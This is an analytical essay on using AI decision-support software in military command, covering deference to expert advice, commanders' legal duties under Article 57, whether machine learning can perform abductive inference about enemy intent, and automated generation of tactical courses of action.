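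Three arguments support the requirement that an advisor understand its advice, and the first is that facts in war change quickly. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a guide with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa gets travellers there just as well as one who knows the way. That holds only while the road is open, because a guide who has only the correct opinion will be no help once a bridge is down.

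Pfaff (2026), who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, notes in *From Reliability to Fit* that even a plan based on perfect information changes the situation, and therefore that information, when it meets the enemy. He therefore thinks commanders should judge a headquarters and its software together, by how well the two revise their picture of the situation over repeated decisions.

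A program doesn't need to understand a plan to adapt it to a change that somebody notices and the program has a field for. Someone can type in the new bridge capacity, run the program again and have a new plan in seconds, faster than any major could produce one. Rerunning the program works less well when people don't recognize that a change matters or when the plan is already under way. A person who doesn't know that the plan depends on the crossing rate may not report mud on the exit road. A new plan that arrives at midnight, with 450 vehicles already across, may differ from the first in ways that confuse everyone who has to carry it out.

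The new plan also has to reach the subordinates who will carry it out. The Army's approach to command relies on them to act without further instructions because they know the purpose of the operation. The captain at the bridge may have no working radio when the first vehicle gets stuck. If he knows from his orders that the brigade must have its guns across by nine, he can push the supply lorries aside and send the guns over. If he has only a numbered list of vehicles, he may well follow it. According to the Army manual, assumptions made during planning can change or compound, and a subordinate may see the risk building before the commander does. He can warn her only if he knows what the assumptions were.

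### Advice has to be open to challenge

The second argument is that a commander needs to be able to disagree with her advisor. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) contrasts two ways of treating an expert. If I treat an expert as an authority, her word replaces my own reasons, which I still have but don't weigh against what she tells me. In the same way, a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing it against being late. If I treat her as an advisor, I weigh her word as evidence, possibly very strong evidence, along with everything else I know. Lackey argues that people should always treat experts as advisors.

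The case for always deferring to a more reliable authority is strong, and it applies to machines at least as well as to people. Lackey calls it the Track Record Argument and takes it from the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. Suppose an authority is right more often than I am. If I make up my own mind first and then give the authority's view some extra weight, I will still sometimes overrule it, and in those cases I will make mistakes at my own higher rate. I can match the authority's record only by following it every time.

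Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. When the green light flashes 75 per cent of the time, rats choose green every time and are right on 75 per cent of trials. People tend to guess green on about three-quarters of trials. If they spread those guesses at random, they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). On this view, a commander who second-guesses a better planner behaves like the people in the experiment.

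Lackey has three replies. First, Raz and Zagzebski allow a person to reject an authority's word when it is outrageous, but anyone who checks for that is already weighing it against other knowledge. Second, a person who follows the authority every time because its word always outweighs her own reasons would have the same track record as someone who puts those reasons aside. Lackey's best reply is that some policies work better than total deference, such as following the authority except when one knows it is wrong.

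A hypothetical example shows both the strength of this reply and where it could fail. Suppose a program recommends the better plan in 80 cases out of 100. In 8 of the other 20, the commander knows something that is missing from the program's data, for instance that this morning's rain has flooded the ford in its plan. If she overrules it in those 8 cases and chooses well, her record rises to 88. But if she also overrules 12 sound recommendations on a hunch and chooses worse plans, it falls to 76, and she would have done better to accept every recommendation. Her right to overrule is valuable only if she can tell a false premise from a conclusion she dislikes, which is much easier if the recommendation comes with its premises. The evidence from wargames on how well officers use this opportunity is discouraging.

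Total deference causes other problems that a headquarters would soon notice. If two planning programs recommend opposite plans, an officer who has stopped weighing the evidence has no way to choose between them. Lackey also warns that someone who has to reject an authority after long relying on it won't have the evidence she needs, because she never collected it. A staff that had let a program keep its running estimates could face the same problem the first time the enemy jammed its link to the program.

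The two ways of treating an expert lead to opposite conclusions about whether she should explain herself. According to the Track Record Argument, an expert who explains herself encourages novices to interfere, which makes her a worse expert. But if she is an advisor, explaining is part of her job. People who want a machine only to produce the best plan and people who also want it to justify the plan often seem to disagree about how to treat an expert, although their argument usually sounds technical.

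A clear explanation is some evidence that a doctor or lawyer is competent, because it is hard to give one without knowing the subject. It is much weaker evidence for a commander advised by a language model, which can write a clear explanation of almost anything, including a bad plan. One part of Lackey's account therefore applies poorly to software. She insists that an expert must be reliable, but she also suggests that people who can't tell which expert is right can at least tell who explains the matter clearly and listens to their concerns.

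### Somebody has to answer for the decision

The third argument is that people who plan and decide on attacks have duties under the law of armed conflict, and they can't carry out some of those duties without knowing the basis of the advice they receive. The main treaty on these duties is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but not ratified it, although the Pentagon's law-of-war manual contains similar duties.

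Article 57 of the protocol begins with a general duty to take constant care, in all military operations, to spare civilians. It then sets out what those who plan or decide on an attack must do:

- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one.
- They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least keep it to a minimum.
- They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Lawyers call this the rule of proportionality.
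- They must give civilians effective warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it.

The article also requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that commanders must exhaust the duties of constant care and precaution before and during any assessment of proportionality. A program that estimates civilian deaths and compares the figure with a limit therefore covers only part of what the law requires. Its estimate could be perfectly accurate even if a small change of plan would have made the attack unnecessary.

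Suppose the planning program also recommends striking an electrical substation that powers both the railway and the pumps that supply a town with water. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes civilian infrastructure in cities as complex and deeply interconnected, and reports that armed forces increasingly use decision-support software to guide decisions that could affect it. If the program only ranks the substation first, the commander can't do what Article 57 requires of her. She needs to know what else the substation supplies, how long the trains would stop, and whether cutting the overhead wires outside the town would stop them just as well. If the enemy switches to diesel locomotives an hour later, the military advantage is largely gone and she may have to cancel the strike, but she will realise this only if she knows what the strike was supposed to achieve.

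Courts judge such decisions by the reasonable-commander standard. In the case of General Stanislav Galić in 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The standard doesn't use hindsight, so the outcome of an attack, good or bad, doesn't by itself determine whether the commander broke the rule. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) considers decision-support systems in relation to this standard.

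The standard could count for or against using a machine. If a program gives good warning of where civilians are sheltering, a commander who ignores it may be failing to make reasonable use of information. But approving a strike with no idea what the recommendation was based on is also hard to call reasonable use. There is little case law on these points. The article and the standard require a commander to make certain judgements, for which she needs the relevant facts in a form she can use, but they don't require her to know how the software works internally.

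The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and works to protect its victims, takes roughly this view. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC says that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. They have to determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and they remain accountable for those determinations. The ICRC does not ask armed forces to give up decision-support systems, and says that well-designed and properly used ones may help to reduce civilian harm. In its guide to military AI, it says these systems should support human decisions rather than impair or replace them. The requirement not to impair decisions is demanding because a system could leave the final decision with a commander and still make her worse at it.

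Moral responsibility extends further than legal liability. The commander answers for the crossing, but a staff officer who gave her a careless estimate has also done something wrong. Both of them know this, which is one reason staff officers check their work. A program can't feel shame or face a court martial, so blaming it achieves nothing, and the people around it have to take on its share of the responsibility. Holding them responsible is fair only if they could have recognised bad advice, so at least one of them needs to understand the advice.

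### Weather forecasts and other things nobody understands

The best objection to all this is that commanders already act on outputs that nobody in the room could explain. In June 1944 General Dwight Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings by a day, and then launched them, largely on the advice of his chief meteorologist, James Stagg. Eisenhower couldn't have made the forecast himself. Modern forecasts come from computer models so large that no meteorologist could do the calculation by hand. Few officers could explain how a satellite receiver finds its position, but they would be foolish to refuse to use one for that reason. On this view, commanders can rely on a plan without understanding it, just as they rely on a forecast.

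But people can check a forecaster's record against the weather without understanding the model. Pfaff accepts this kind of reliability as a reason to trust software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can check its answers and retrain it. He doesn't think it is a reason to trust software that makes plans or predicts what an enemy will do. A plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and a plan that succeeds may have rested on a false correlation.

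Real operations are also too rare to provide much of a record. If commanders followed a program's plan in 20 operations and succeeded in 16, the observed success rate would be 80 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. Even that range assumes that the operations were alike and independent, which they wouldn't be. A brave battalion or an incompetent enemy could explain several of the successes. Simulations can supply thousands more trials, but they only test the plan against a simulated enemy, which may behave differently from the real one.

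A forecast of heavy rain after midnight is only a prediction, so the commander still has to judge whether to cross the river. A recommended plan already contains a judgement about how much risk to accept, and she can't see that judgement unless she asks.

A meteorologist usually understands a forecast well enough to say which part is doubtful and what would change it, so a commander can question the forecast even though she can't reproduce it. Lackey answers a similar objection about novices, who may be unable to assess anything an expert says about, for example, gunshot residue. She points out that a novice can have good evidence that the expert is reliable, and that relying heavily on the expert for this reason is still weighing evidence.

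The objection does succeed against the stronger requirement that an advisor understand every calculation behind a plan. A staff can take the bridge's capacity or a gun's range from software it couldn't have written, provided someone has tested that software. But an advisor does need to understand how these figures support the recommendation. A commander's own intuitive decision may also come without reasons, but she has the authority to make it and will answer for it. There is less reason to accept an unexplained recommendation from a program, unless testing can take the place of reasons.

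### The machine, the officer or the commander

Even if someone has to understand a recommendation, it doesn't have to be the machine. A program could produce a plan by a method that involves no understanding, and the major could study the plan until she was able to defend it herself. The major would then be the advisor who meets the requirement, and the program would be closer to a reference book.

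Lackey has an example that shows what happens when the officer in the middle hasn't done the studying. Matilda, an experienced cancer doctor, has a day off when a patient's scans arrive, so her colleague Nancy, who is also very competent, reads them. Just before the appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and Matilda gives this to the patient as her own diagnosis. It is correct, and Lackey accepts that Matilda may know that it is. But Lackey still thinks Matilda shouldn't have asserted it as an expert, because Matilda can't answer any questions about it. Lackey calls this isolated second-hand knowledge, because Matilda has it only from someone else and knows almost nothing else about the matter.

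A major who presents a program's plan after reading only its first page is in Matilda's position. Her rank and confident manner make things worse, because the commander will probably assume she has done the work, as staff officers normally have. The commander might ask harder questions if the plan appeared on a screen under the program's name.

Wilcox and Metcalf think the solution is for the officer to own the plan. In their account, good staff officers treat a problem as if its outcome affected them personally, for the sake of the commander who will act on their advice and the soldiers who will carry it out. They say software must therefore allow "ownership transfer". Planners should use the software to increase their own understanding, because a person will brief the plan and live with the consequences. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they put it to a program.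 If the program starts to erode the planners' grasp of the plan or the mission, they should stop using it at once and not resume until they have recovered that grasp.

This is sensible advice, but ownership in their sense includes both being answerable for a plan and understanding it, and the major can have the first without the second. An army can easily make her answerable by putting her name on the plan, but she needs time to understand it. Without that time, the commander gets someone to blame but no better advice. Legal responsibility stays with the commander even when the major owns the plan, as Wilcox and Metcalf agree.

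Their rule about stopping is also hard to follow in practice. An officer who is losing her grasp of a plan may not notice, because a well-written document can make her feel that she understands it. She would do better to have a colleague ask her the five questions with the screen switched off. If she can't say what would make her recommend waiting, she isn't ready to brief the plan.

All of this takes time, and the software's main attraction is speed. If the program drafts a plan in a minute and the major needs two hours to master it, the headquarters still saves a lot of time compared with a day of planning. But if the decision is due in ten minutes, the program saves no time unless she presents a plan she doesn't understand. The benefit of machine planning therefore depends partly on how quickly people can absorb a plan, which faster software does little to change.

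Pfaff argues that thinking in a combat unit is spread across people, tools and surroundings, so understanding belongs to the whole arrangement. He wants armies to ask whether the people and machines together notice what matters, form plausible explanations of it and revise those explanations in time, rather than treat an AI model as a staff officer whose estimate is either accurate or not. This is realistic about headquarters, where no single person understands everything in a divisional plan. The plan depends on both the engineer's knowledge of the bridge and the intelligence officer's knowledge of the enemy's reserves.

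If knowledge is divided among the staff, there may be nobody who can answer the commander. For example, if the engineer assumes that the program allowed for the mud, and the program's operator assumes that the engineer entered it, the advice can leave out the mud even though someone at headquarters knows about it. Dividing the knowledge is fine as long as the commander can put each of the five questions to a particular person and get an answer before she has to decide. That person may use the program to help find the answer.

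The commander needs to understand less of the detail than her staff but more of the purpose. She can leave the crossing rate to the engineers, but she must decide for herself whether stopping the trains is worth the danger to the brigade, or whether the harm to a town would be excessive. The Army manual says that commanders cannot just approve staff products made without their input, and that rule should apply at least as strongly when software has made most of the product. If she has time for only two of the five questions, she should probably ask what would change the recommendation and what the major is least sure of, because the answers tell her what to watch for once the first vehicles are on the bridge.

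## Whether machine learning can make the inferences command requires

In the plan for the river crossing, the major is least sure of what the enemy will do. The staff can't measure an enemy commander's intentions and has to infer them from scraps of evidence, such as a single radio intercept. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023), the best-known argument against machine advisors, argues that machine learning can't make this kind of inference, and that larger and better-trained models won't be able to either.

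### Hunter and Bowen's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. The nature of war demands command decisions based on abductive logic, which reasons from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it.
2. Machine learning, or "narrow AI", relies on inductive logic, which reasons from observed cases to a pattern or to the next case.
3. Neither kind of logic can take the place of the other.
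4. More data or computing power therefore won't overcome AI's limited usefulness in command, whether tactical or strategic.

If this is right, higher test scores are no reason to expect a model to become a better advisor. A program with records of 10,000 radio silences can estimate more accurately than one with records of 100 how often an attack follows a silence, but neither estimate explains why the radios are silent on a particular night.

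Hunter and Bowen credit the initial idea for their paper to the computer scientist Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI*. They submitted the paper in early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the journal accepted it in July 2023. The systems they discuss include the chess machine Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo and IBM's quiz program Watson. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering came later.

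They reject predictions that AI will make command decisions, and also predictions that it will assist with them. They still see some use for AI in armed forces. Their interview in *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions* (2025), an episode of the conflict podcast Angry Planet, covers "the very real military uses of AI" and the claim that choosing targets is a command decision.

The argument is weaker against machine assistance than against machine command. A map can't make abductive inferences, but it still helps an officer who can. To show that a machine can't usefully assist, Hunter and Bowen would also have to show either that abduction is the only help worth having or that a machine without it will mislead the people it assists. The second claim is plausible.

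Hunter and Bowen also draw on mathematics, and call undecidability the biggest hurdle they identify for military AI. A problem is undecidable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. Alex Churchill and colleagues proved in 2019 that working out who will win a game of Magic: The Gathering is undecidable. The proof rules out a perfect planner of any kind, human or machine, so it has no bearing on whether a machine's guesses are better or worse than an officer's.

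### Explaining a radio silence

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced the term abduction, gave its form in 1903. In slightly simplified words it is:

- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be no surprise.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Suppose an enemy brigade beyond the river normally talks on its radios all night, but at ten o'clock the radios fall silent. An imminent attack would explain the silence, because troops often stop transmitting to hide their preparations. This is reason to suspect an attack but not to conclude that one is coming, since the brigade might also be withdrawing quietly, or its communications might have broken down.

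Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change probabilities, shows how to compare these explanations. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, its probability before the silence. It also has a likelihood, the probability that the radios would fall silent if the hypothesis were true. For each hypothesis H and the evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

where P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses. The result is the posterior, the probability after the evidence.

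| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of silence | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Attack | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Before ten o'clock the staff thought withdrawal twice as likely as attack. Attack is now the leading hypothesis, although it is no more likely than the other two combined. Silence is most likely if there has been a breakdown, but a breakdown was improbable to begin with and is still the least likely of the three.

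A machine can do this calculation perfectly and redo it whenever a new report comes in. The numbers it starts from could come partly from induction, such as from records of what this enemy did after earlier silences. The arithmetic is deduction, because the posteriors follow necessarily from the priors and likelihoods. But neither the records nor the arithmetic explains why the table has these three rows. Peirce's schema doesn't explain it either, because someone must already have thought of the hypothesis A before writing the second line.

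Abduction can therefore mean two things. Peirce was mostly interested in how people come up with a hypothesis worth testing, while many later philosophers use the word for choosing the best of the available explanations. The encyclopedia entry that Hunter and Bowen cite, by the philosopher Igor Douven, distinguishes the two senses. Machines have been able to choose from a list of explanations for decades, so the serious disagreement is over whether they can come up with one that isn't on the list.

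### The hypothesis nobody listed

The enemy might have switched off the radios to make the division expect an attack that isn't coming. Deception isn't in the table, so its prior is in effect zero, and no evidence can raise it because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

Suppose an officer adds deception as a fourth explanation, with a prior of 0.1, and shrinks the other three priors by a tenth. If the deception consists of going silent, silence is certain, so its likelihood is 1. The posteriors become 0.23 for withdrawal, 0.40 for attack, 0.17 for breakdown and 0.21 for deception. Attack is still the most probable, and adding deception seems to have made only a modest difference.

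The difference becomes much larger when a drone photographs rows of tanks in an open field. A brigade about to attack would usually hide its tanks, so the staff puts the likelihood of this photograph at 0.3 if an attack is coming. The likelihood is 0.02 for a withdrawal, 0.05 for a breakdown, and 0.8 if the enemy wants the division to see tanks. Assuming the photograph and the silence are independent under each hypothesis, the staff can multiply again.

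With the original three hypotheses, the probability of an attack is now 90 per cent. With deception added to the list, it is 40 per cent, and the probability of deception is 56 per cent. The data and the arithmetic are the same in both cases. Someone who sees only the first result would probably consider 90 per cent high enough to move the artillery.

A machine that only assists could do harm by reporting a high confidence that is correct given the explanations on its list but badly wrong about the enemy. Adding a row labelled "something else" would be a sensible precaution, but the row is hard to use because nobody can say how likely a photograph of tanks would be if "something else" were true. An officer who has thought of deception can also think of a test for it, such as checking the tanks for engine heat.

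A traditional planning program has only the hypotheses that its developers or users entered. Military history is full of false radio traffic and dummy tanks, so a language model asked to explain the silence would very probably include deception in its answer. But it could just as easily list thirty other explanations, and the list would be useful to a commander only if the staff could tell which four deserved a patrol or a drone.

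### How much of command is abduction

The Duke of Wellington is supposed to have described the whole business of war as an effort to "find out what you don't know by what you do", which he called guessing what was on the other side of the hill. A guess about troops nobody can see is closer to abduction than to "the art of deduction", as Wilcox and Metcalf describe it when they quote him. Hunter and Bowen are surely right that commanders need to make such guesses.

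Command also requires other kinds of inference. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, also doubts that inductive prediction works well in war, and wants AI to be a tool rather than the decision-maker, but describes military intelligence as resting on deduction and induction. The radio example used both, along with abduction, and a good hypothesis would not have helped the staff if they had known nothing of the enemy's habits. A machine that could do only the induction could still be worth consulting for that.

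Gallitelli illustrates a warning about numbers with a story that the military historian James Willbanks tells as a joke. In 1967, Pentagon officials enter everything they can count, including ships, tanks, helicopters and ammunition, into the computers in the basement. In the usual version, they ask when the United States will win in Vietnam, and the answer is that it won in 1965. The counts left out North Vietnam's willingness to keep fighting, and a bigger computer would have produced the same answer from them. This supports the view that more computing power can't make up for a missing hypothesis, although the officials could have entered a different one.

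Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, makes the broader criticism that machine learning may not be able to reliably replace people in making sense of observations. This is the "orient" step of the OODA loop, a model of decision-making by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, in which a fighter repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Johnson also thinks that keeping AI to tactical tasks would do little to contain its effects on strategy. In the river example, a false figure of 90 per cent about one brigade could lead a division to attack first, and governments would have to deal with the consequences. This is a good reason for caution even about tactical advice, but the risk depends on how people act on a wrong answer, whichever kind of logic produced it.

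Some sceptics also use "abduction" to mean reasoning about something without precedent. Wilcox and Metcalf define it as the ability to make inferences about new problems, and cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. Explaining a radio silence is abduction in Peirce's sense, but it isn't a new problem, because armies have been doing it for a century. A problem can also be new without calling for an explanation, as when a commander has to use an unfamiliar weapon. Finding explanations and handling new problems need separate tests, because a machine might be able to do one without the other.

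Ahmad (2026), in The Forge's *How the Nature of Warfare Affects the AI Optimism*, repeats Hunter and Bowen's argument and gives a recent example of a new situation. In the May 2025 crisis, India and Pakistan fired surface-to-surface missiles and one-way attack drones at each other's military infrastructure for the first time. A program that had learned only from their earlier crises would probably have predicted a milder exchange. But Ahmad also thinks each side's tolerance for risk was ambiguous and unpredictable, and he gives no evidence that human analysts predicted the exchange any better.

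People sometimes get such inferences wrong. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence officers watched Egyptian forces gather along the Suez Canal and mostly took it for an exercise, because they believed Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles. They had considered an attack but gave it far too low a prior probability. Command may need good abductive inference even if commanders aren't reliably good at it, so a fair comparison has to measure both the machine and the staff.

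### Training by induction and reasoning by other means

The claim that machine learning relies on induction is most convincing for training. Developers derive a general pattern from examples, such as labelled photographs or existing text.

A trained model may be capable of more than induction. People wrote its training text, which includes diagnoses, detective stories, accident reports and intelligence assessments, in which someone notices an odd fact and proposes a cause. From these texts, the model may learn a way of proposing causes that also works on facts the texts never mention. Medical students also learn diagnosis partly from past cases, and they can go on to diagnose new ones.

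*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends roughly this position. It accepts that critics were right to compare early language models to parrots, but argues that the comparison no longer fits models trained to reason in steps. It claims that these models do both inductive and abductive reasoning easily because of how developers train them. The claim is partly philosophical, since the paper counts it as reasoning if a model goes through the steps of an explanation and reaches a sound hypothesis, whether or not a human mind would do it the same way.

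Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of output. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, they argue that models generate text from learned associations and perform no abductive inference. The output can look abductive because models learn from human writing, which contains the structure of people's reasoning, and chatbot design often strengthens the impression. They give examples in which models produce plausible hypotheses and imitate checking them without doing the reasoning that either step requires.

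A commander needs to know whether the hypotheses respond to the evidence, whether or not that counts as reasoning. Adding a fact to the radio example would help to show this. Suppose the division's own electronic-warfare unit switched on a powerful jammer at one minute to ten. The brigade's radios would then have gone quiet whatever its commander intended, so silence has a likelihood of 1 under every hypothesis. The posteriors return to the priors, and withdrawal is again the most likely explanation at 60 per cent.

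A model that weighs evidence should drop its warning of an attack when someone mentions the jammer that could explain the radio silence. A model that only associates radio silence with attacks may keep the warning and add a fluent sentence about jamming. Testers could see the difference in the model's answers, particularly if they varied the jammer's timing, range and frequency so that it explained the silence in only some cases. Floridi and colleagues could still deny that a model passing this test performs abduction, but the dispute would matter much less to a headquarters.

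Machines can also use methods other than learning from examples. Hunter and Bowen themselves treat Deep Blue as an exception, and note that IBM gave Watson human-written rules to guide its inferences. According to Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018), Pentagon and intelligence research agencies were funding software specifically for abduction, which would gather evidence automatically and help gauge an adversary's intentions. The effort followed the 9/11 Commission's criticism of the intelligence agencies and directives to examine alternative hypotheses more formally. The limits of one method need not limit the whole system, because a headquarters could combine a language model that proposes explanations with a program that does the Bayesian arithmetic.

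Induction therefore can't replace abduction as a form of logic, but this shows less about machines than it seems to. An engineer can build a system that uses both, and training on examples might produce one that does so without anyone designing it to. We would have to test a trained system to find out whether it does.

### The exercise that left out Taiwan

Wilcox and Metcalf cite an exercise at the US Army War College as direct evidence that the machines fail. On 1 July 2025, in a simulated national-security crisis, Army strategists on their basic course had to propose US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. They could use Donovan, a generative AI tool made by Scale AI. Its first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students finally proposed.

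After the exercise, the lead facilitator said that student proposals had been neglecting Taiwan and the wider region since Taiwan dropped out of the news. The students had left Taiwan out all day, and Donovan had never suggested it. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that Donovan could only return language based on its training data, and that raising Taiwan would have required abductive inference.

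The tool's failure to raise Taiwan doesn't show that it is incapable of abduction, any more than the students' same failure shows that Army strategists are. The exercise had no control team working on the same scenario without the tool or with a different one, and Wilcox and Metcalf don't report rerunning the prompts to see whether Taiwan came up.

Taiwan is also an odd test of abduction, because it comes up so often in writing about conflict between the United States and China that a machine working purely by association should have mentioned it quickly. The omission looks more like a failure of induction, or a result of prompts that kept the model to the scenario it was given. The facilitator noticed the omission by comparing this class with earlier ones, which is induction, an inference from observed cases to a pattern.

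The model was old as well. Wilcox and Metcalf name OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model behind Donovan in another game on 18 July, though they don't name the model used on 1 July. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was not trained to reason at length before answering. The exercise still shows that a team can use a language model for a whole day without learning that it has overlooked something obvious, which a staff should know if it expects the tool to catch its omissions.

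A better experiment would give the same crisis to several dozen teams, half with a current model and half without, and leave one important consideration out of the scenario. Judges who didn't know which teams had the model would count how many teams raised it. The organisers could also ask the model what the team had failed to consider, since it might identify the gap when asked even if it hadn't mentioned it during drafting.

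### Tests of abduction and of new problems

Outside the War College, researchers have tested models on abduction with large sets of short problems. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) generates its questions automatically from facts and rules that can be written in formal logic. Each question requires the model to use both induction and abduction to propose hypotheses that explain the observations. Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, a simpler explanation is better. For example, if a model learns that every animal of some invented species is slow, one rule about the species explains this better than a separate rule for each animal.

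Models were highly accurate when the system of categories was shallow and one hypothesis was enough. Showing them worked examples generally gave moderate improvements, as did reinforcement learning with answers a program can check, which developers have used mainly to improve deduction. These results suggest that training can help, but that methods which worked well for deduction may not work equally well for abduction.

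*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares deduction and abduction directly, and finds that models such as GPT and Llama generally do worse at abduction. The problems use syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. From "every brigade about to attack turns off its radios" and "this brigade is about to attack", we can deduce that this brigade turns off its radios. In abduction, we start from the same rule and the silent radios, and infer that the brigade may be about to attack. That inference would be a fallacy in deduction, so a model has to treat it as an error in one task and a reasonable guess in the other.

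The researchers also wanted to know whether models share people's belief bias. Earlier work had found that models, like people, tend to reject valid conclusions that contradict common beliefs. The same tendency in abductive reasoning would be dangerous to a staff, because an enemy planning a surprise will look for something the other side considers unbelievable.

The broadest review is *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), which surveys the research and tests a range of open and commercial models on standard abduction problems. It concludes that abductive reasoning in language models is still at an early stage, despite the models' impressive overall progress. Its suggestions for improvement include rewarding models in training for explanations that are coherent, simple and robust to new evidence, and dividing the work among components that propose, criticise and revise hypotheses, much as one officer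 on a staff argues the enemy's side.

These results fit neither Hunter and Bowen's "fundamental" barrier nor the more confident claims for reasoning models. Machines do some abduction, at least judging by their answers, but less well than deduction. The tests are also easier than work in a headquarters in one important way. They have known answers and include all the facts needed to reach them, whereas an intelligence officer may have to realise that the decisive fact is missing and send someone to look for it.

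A separate test, ARC-AGI-3, measures how well machines deal with new problems. It consists of small interactive games, all of which people can solve. The games have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. If pressing a key unexpectedly opens a door, the player forms a hypothesis about the key and presses it again elsewhere. This is fairly close to Peirce's abduction followed by a test.

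Even a perfect score would leave much of a commander's problem untested. In the games, the rules stay the same while the player learns them, a wrong move kills nobody, a solution always exists, and no opponent arranges the evidence to mislead the player. A commander at a river may be able to make only one crossing, and her first attempt will change what the enemy does next. A model could do well at such games, at fitting units and fuel into a plan, or in a simulated crisis, without anyone learning whether it would recognize the tanks in the open field as a deception.

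### An enemy who chooses the evidence

Sceptics have a good case even without the claim that machines never perform abduction. They can argue that a model's hypotheses come from patterns in human writing, as Floridi and colleagues maintain, and are therefore good when the situation resembles something people have written about. In situations with no such precedent, which an enemy has every reason to create, the model will produce a hypothesis in the same confident prose, and its reader won't be able to tell which hypotheses to trust.

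Hunter and Bowen cite a real example from Go. In February 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 games out of 15. He used a plan that researchers had found by having another program search for weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board, and the program failed to respond even when the group was nearly lost. A decent human player would have seen the danger. The program had played millions of games against itself, but never one in which its opponent used this plan.

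Hunter and Bowen also mention a program that beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020. They agree with Goldfarb and Lindsay that this is doubtful evidence of military skill, because a simpler threat fooled the program after it had adapted too closely to complicated ones. In both cases a high average score hid a weakness, and an opponent who finds such a weakness can exploit it every time.

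The usual preference for simple explanations makes this worse. It serves scientists well because no one arranges natural evidence to mislead them. In the radio example, the enemy arranged the silence and the tanks so that one hypothesis, a coming attack, would explain both. A developer who rewards a model for simple, coherent explanations may be training it to accept a well-made deception.

Experienced officers fall for deception too. German commanders kept troops near Calais for weeks after the Normandy landings in 1944, partly because the Allies had invented an army group in south-east England and supplied it with radio traffic and dummy equipment. But different officers tend to make different mistakes. If ten divisions use the same model, a trick that works on one will probably work on all ten. An enemy who obtains a copy of the model can also test the trick on it in private as often as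 he likes.

This version of the argument is about reliability against a particular enemy, so armed forces can test it, and better models could in principle overcome it. Testers would need cases of deception that the model can't recognise from its training data. The Calais deception would be unsuitable because there are books about it, and a model may identify it from the first few details. Records of classified exercises would be more useful, provided they are absent from the training data and include some silences that turned out to mean nothing.

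## How machines produce and rank tactical courses of action

A staff has plenty of planning to do even when it can't tell what the enemy intends. It has to match units to tasks, fit their movements to the roads, fuel and hours of darkness available, and discard plans that won't work. Computers are good at this. Planning software usually takes an estimate of the enemy as one of its inputs, works out which plans the division could carry out, and ranks them. Ranking is harder to automate than it looks, because it depends on how much the commander is willing to lose.

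### From an order to a ranked list

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how software could carry out the whole planning process, following the same stages as human planners, from mission analysis to the choice of a plan. The South Korean design is a proposal, and the paper reports no test of it.

In the first stage, a language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the unit's tasks, purpose and limits. Other software maps the enemy's positions. It starts from the enemy's doctrine, which might put command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills. It then fits that layout to the terrain and corrects it as drones and scouts find units. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. If the enemy commander ignores his doctrine, the estimated positions will probably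 be wrong.

The program then needs candidate plans, and the simplest way to get them is to list combinations. Suppose the division at the river has three possible sites for its working bridge, four possible starting times and five battalions that could lead. That makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 candidates. Constraints, the conditions that every plan must meet, remove most of them:

- The crossing takes eight hours and must finish before the enemy's reserves arrive at nine in the morning. Starting at one or three in the morning is too late, so only nine and eleven in the evening remain, and 30 candidates are left.
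- Two of the five battalions have no fuel until after midnight, which leaves 18.
- At one site the far bank is too steep for vehicles, which leaves 12.

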